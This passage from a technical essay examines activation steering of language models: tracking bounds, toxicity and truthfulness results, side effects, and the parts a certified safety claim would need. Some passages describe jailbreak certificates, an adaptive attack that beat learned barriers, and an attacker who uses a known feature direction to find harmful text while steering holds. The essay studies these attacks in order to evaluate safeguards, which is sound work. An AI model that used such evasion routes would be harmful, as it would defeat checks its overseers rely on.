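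Increasing the feature strength can also raise a single token's probability at first and then lower it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model with steered logits $W(h+\alpha v)$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. As $\alpha$ increases, each token's logit changes at a constant rate $c_i = w_i^\top v$, where $w_i^\top$ is the token's row of $W$. Differentiating the softmax shows that a token's probability rises only while its rate exceeds the average rate across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average increases with $\alpha$, so it eventually exceeds the rate of almost every token.

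If three tokens have rates 2, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%, their probabilities are about 34%, 32% and 34% at $\alpha = 2.25$, and about 84%, 14% and 3% at $\alpha = 4$. The second token might be a good word for the concept, but its probability rises and then falls as stronger steering favours the first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern in their model, which assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, and they found the same pattern in experiments on eleven real models. The total probability of the target concept's tokens keeps rising, but it becomes concentrated on fewer and fewer words. Since the peak's position depends on the context, the same setpoint can lie before the peak for one prompt and beyond it for another.

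The factor $e^{2\eta}$ also applies only to the softmax probabilities. The 30% sampling cutoff in the toxicity tests can magnify a small change in these probabilities. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 30.1% and 25%. The first reaches the cutoff alone, so the model always chooses it. If the first falls to 29.9%, the model keeps both, and the second token's chance of being chosen rises from zero to 46%.

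### From one token to a whole answer

Each chosen token starts a new run through the layers, with a new initial error that the tracking theorem doesn't bound. The token also changes the layer maps, so a guarantee for the whole answer needs constants that hold for every text the model might produce. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which studies guarantees against tampered training data, identifies the same obstacle. Changing one token changes the distribution of every later one, so a certificate for a single prediction doesn't extend to generated text.

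Suppose that someone nevertheless certifies a failure chance of at most 0.1% at each token, whatever text came before. The certificate then permits these chances of at least one failure:

| Length of the answer | Permitted chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% |
| 5,000 tokens | 99.3% |

If the 0.1% risk per token is only an average over contexts, the upper limit on the total risk is the sum of the per-token risks, which reaches 100% at 1,000 tokens. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 tokens below 1% requires a per-token limit of about 0.001%.

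*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to calculations of this kind because they assume the same error rate at every token. In its model, errors are likely at a few key tokens, while syntax and context leave little room for error at the rest. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens can fail, an error rate of 0.1% at each gives just a 4.9% chance of at least one error. The objection is reasonable when the aim is to predict how often models fail. To certify a model's behaviour, however, someone would have to identify the key tokens in advance and prove the lower rate at the other 950.

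The same work points out that models often correct themselves in later tokens. This helps with a wrong step in a calculation but not with dangerous instructions that the user has already read. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) define harm so that once the beginning of a response is harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly adds the error of each new token to the errors already made, and a text that exceeds its total error budget can never get back under it.

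*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes a result showing that next-token training can entirely avoid errors that grow with sequence length if the model can represent the true distribution of the data. This offers little reassurance about steering, which deliberately moves the model away from the distribution it learned.

The logit bound is even weaker over a long text. The probability of a given answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so over $n$ tokens the bound allows that probability to change by a factor of up to $e^{2\eta n}$. Keeping this factor below 2 for 1,000 tokens requires $\eta \le 0.00035$. With the constants from the Gemma example, the tracking error would have to stay below 0.0007% of the activation's length, and 16-bit rounding can introduce an error more than 500 times as large. Combining worst-case constants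 therefore can't turn a bound on activation error into a useful bound on long texts, however good the controller is.

### What the toxicity and truthfulness tests measured

The evidence about whole answers comes from tests. In five rounds of 1,000 prompts, A-LQR reduced the share of toxic continuations by Llama-3-8B from 5.14% to 0.12%, or about six in 5,000. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate on that prompt collection runs from 0.04% to 0.26%.

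A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the collection could produce toxic text every time and barely change this average. Skifstad and colleagues also chose the settings for each method that gave the lowest toxicity without an unacceptable loss of fluency, so the reported figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

Results vary across prompts and models. With the same steering directions but prompts from a collection of online comments, Llama-3-8B's rate of toxic continuations fell from 7.18% to 0.24%. In a separate comparison with only highly toxic prompts, it fell from 39.67% to 1.3% at $\lambda = 2.5$. Steering removed about 97% of toxic continuations in each case, but the remaining rate was up to ten times as high. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the rate on the original prompt collection fell only from 5.64% to 1.12%.

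For Gemma-2-9B, the test on online comments produced no toxic continuations. Nazeri and colleagues interpret such results with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If this test also had 5,000 independent trials, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0 to 0.074%.

Steering toward truthfulness produced large gains, in some models at a clear cost. The next table gives the share of truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions, as scored by another language model, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

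| Model | Truthful, unsteered | Truthful, A-LQR | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.44% | 65.80% | 64.71% | 65.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.62% | 73.17% | 51.94% | 48.76% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 55.15% | 80.81% | 78.80% | 71.66% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 57.02% | 86.78% | 82.83% | 75.40% |

The two Qwen models lost more than seven points on MMLU. ODESteer, which moves activations in several small steps along a learned field of directions, avoided such a loss: it brought Qwen-2.5-14B to 75.03% truthful answers and left MMLU at 78.08%. A-LQR's contrast prompts also came from the multiple-choice version of the truthfulness benchmark, which contains the same questions as the test, so part of the gain may not extend to other questions.

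A toxicity classifier scores gibberish as non-toxic, so a safety claim based on it also needs a measure of whether the model is still useful. At $\lambda = 2$, a PID controller tracking the same setpoints as A-LQR reduced the toxicity of Qwen-2.5-3B on highly toxic prompts from 32% to zero. But the text became repetitive and incoherent, so the number of different words as a share of all words fell from 0.20 to 0.03. A-LQR at $\lambda = 2.5$ left 2.0% of continuations toxic but kept the share of different words at 0.18. The PID controller did less damage to the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, reaching zero toxicity at $\lambda = 1.5$ with only a moderate loss of variety.

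### Side effects on other behaviours

Most evaluations measure a handful of side effects that the researchers chose in advance. Ong, Sim and colleagues (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changes a fixed list of 67. They steered three models at five strengths, had an independent model score every response from 1 to 4, and fitted a line to the scores as the strength increased. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. On Gemma-3-4B, making the model take more initiative changed 36 other behaviours.

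About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made responses more elaborate or more terse. The remaining effects matter more for safety because they were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

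The dot product of two feature directions can't explain this, since it is the same in both orders. Cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the unit vectors, accounted for at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant for 23%. A steering direction's similarity to the refusal direction also did not correlate positively with its effect on refusals. Someone who checks that a steering direction is nearly perpendicular to a safety feature therefore learns little about whether steering will affect that feature.

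The linear model of the layers suggests a reason. If $v_k$ is the steered direction after layer $k-1$ and $y$ is another feature's direction at the end, each unit of push along $v_k$ changes that feature by $y^\top A_{T-1}\cdots A_k\,v_k$. This expression generally changes when the two features are swapped, and it can be large even if their directions are perpendicular at every layer. Ong and colleagues forecast side effects in a similar way, using unsteered text to learn a map of how pushes travel between two layers. Their method predicted the correct sign for 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged. An engineer who has stored the Jacobians for A-LQR could calculate such forecasts before steering.

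A second approach charges the controller for the damage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, consider a change $x - h$ to an activation and define its collateral damage as

$$(x-h)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-h) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary activations. A push in a direction that the model uses heavily therefore costs more than an equally long push in one it rarely uses. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. LQR could use the same measure by setting $R_k$ to a multiple of $\Sigma$, plus a small multiple of the identity to ensure that every direction has a cost.

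Comparisons between methods suggest that none yet avoids the trade-off between expressing a concept strongly and limiting side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma models, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Every activation-steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. On non-English prompts, the intended effect often survived while the side effects got worse. The methods they describe don't include A-LQR, so how it would compare is unknown.

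### What a behavioural safety claim would have to state

A usable claim might be that, for any prompt of up to 2,000 tokens from an attacker who can query the model but cannot see its activations, the first 500 tokens of the answer have at most a 1% chance of containing text that a named classifier marks as harmful. The tracking theorem provides none of the parts of this claim, and each requires separate work.

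The first part is a specification of harm. Nazeri and colleagues define it as a set of forbidden responses, which in practice means an oracle that labels any text, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any mistake in the oracle's labels carries over to the claim. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* separates such a specification from stability, which requires the output to stay exactly the same. Tracking is closer to stability because it limits the distance from a reference. But many texts far from the reference are harmless, and a harmful text may differ from the reference by only one word.

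The range of inputs also matters. Nazeri and colleagues solve the problem for one fixed prompt and one maximum length. Even then, it takes thousands of sampled responses, none of them harmful, to show that fewer than 0.1% of responses are harmful. *BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds for a prompt by exploring the model's output distribution, including unlikely responses that random sampling rarely finds. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of a whole generation configuration with high confidence, with risk defined by a separate guardrail model's classifications. The steering strength $\lambda$ could in principle be one setting in that configuration.

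Current certificates can be very wide. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe response to each of ten prompts when a randomly sampled jailbreak accompanies the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the median lower bound was 0.57 and the median upper bound was 1.00. For one prompt, the bounds were 0.04 and 0.95. Some results were still informative. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an upper bound of 0.21 on three prompts, so its responses to them were mostly unsafe.

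An adversary would choose a jailbreak that works, so a random sample of jailbreaks does not represent one. The claim therefore has to specify what the attacker knows and can change, and how many attempts are allowed. In the tests of learned barriers, an adaptive attack succeeded about half the time on a model that had resisted all the known attacks. An attacker who knows the feature direction could look for harmful text that the model can write while the feature strength stays exactly at its setpoint.

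Finally, the claim needs a validated link from feature to output, for instance a limit on how often the text is harmful when the setpoint error is below some value. Measuring this link on ordinary text isn't enough, because steering produces activations that no prompt produces. An experiment would have to steer at several strengths, record the feature strength reached and the oracle's label for the text, fit a relation between them, and test it on new prompts and attacks. Skifstad and colleagues report how toxicity changes with $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ is the requested strength, which may differ from the strength achieved.

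Feature directions can also help disprove a safety claim, even without a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues arrange all possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. They use a difference-in-means direction to find branches that are likely to contain harmful text, then add up the original model's probabilities for the harmful responses they find. A poor direction may make the search find fewer harmful responses, but the sum can never exceed the true probability of harm, so the claim is false if the sum exceeds the promised 1%.

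### Tracking bounds as runtime checks

Although a tracking bound can't establish safe behaviour, it can show when a controller is working outside the conditions it was designed for. At each layer, the controller can compute the whole disturbance by subtracting the linear prediction from the measured error:

$$d_k = \delta z_{k+1} - A_k\,\delta z_k - u_k .$$

This takes one matrix multiplication per layer and about as much memory as the gain matrices. If $d_k$ exceeds the limit that the bound assumed, the system can withhold the token and pass the prompt to another safeguard.

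Such an alarm would mean that the prompt is unusual, not necessarily that the answer is harmful. Linearisation errors grew when prompts mixed Japanese and code, so harmless users would trigger it too. False alarms add up over a long text, as failures do. The threshold should therefore apply to the largest disturbance in a whole answer, and an engineer could set it by conformal prediction on complete answers.

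Other runtime checks predict the text more directly. Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens, run the same tokens through the unsteered model and compare the hidden states. From the differences, a classifier predicts whether steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. Its macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the three outcomes and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.8 for concepts in its training data and 0.7 for new ones. The classifier is too unreliable to be the only safeguard, but it learned from labelled responses, so it has a tested link to the text, which tracking errors lack.

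A bound can also support one step of a longer safety argument. For any specified set of prompts,

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{tracking fails}] + \Pr[\text{harm and tracking holds}] .$$

If tracking fails in at most 0.5% of answers, and at most 1% of answers are harmful while tracking holds, then at most 1.5% are harmful overall. The first term requires evidence about the layers, and the second requires evidence about the text. If the operator withholds every answer in which tracking fails, the first term becomes zero.

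This division helps little for feature strength alone, because an exact clamp already makes the first term zero on every prompt, leaving only the second. A trajectory bound could be more useful because it confines the whole activation to a known region, which testers could search for activations that lead to harmful text. The region would have to be small enough to search, which is unlikely under A-LQR's rule because it leaves errors in thousands of directions uncorrected.
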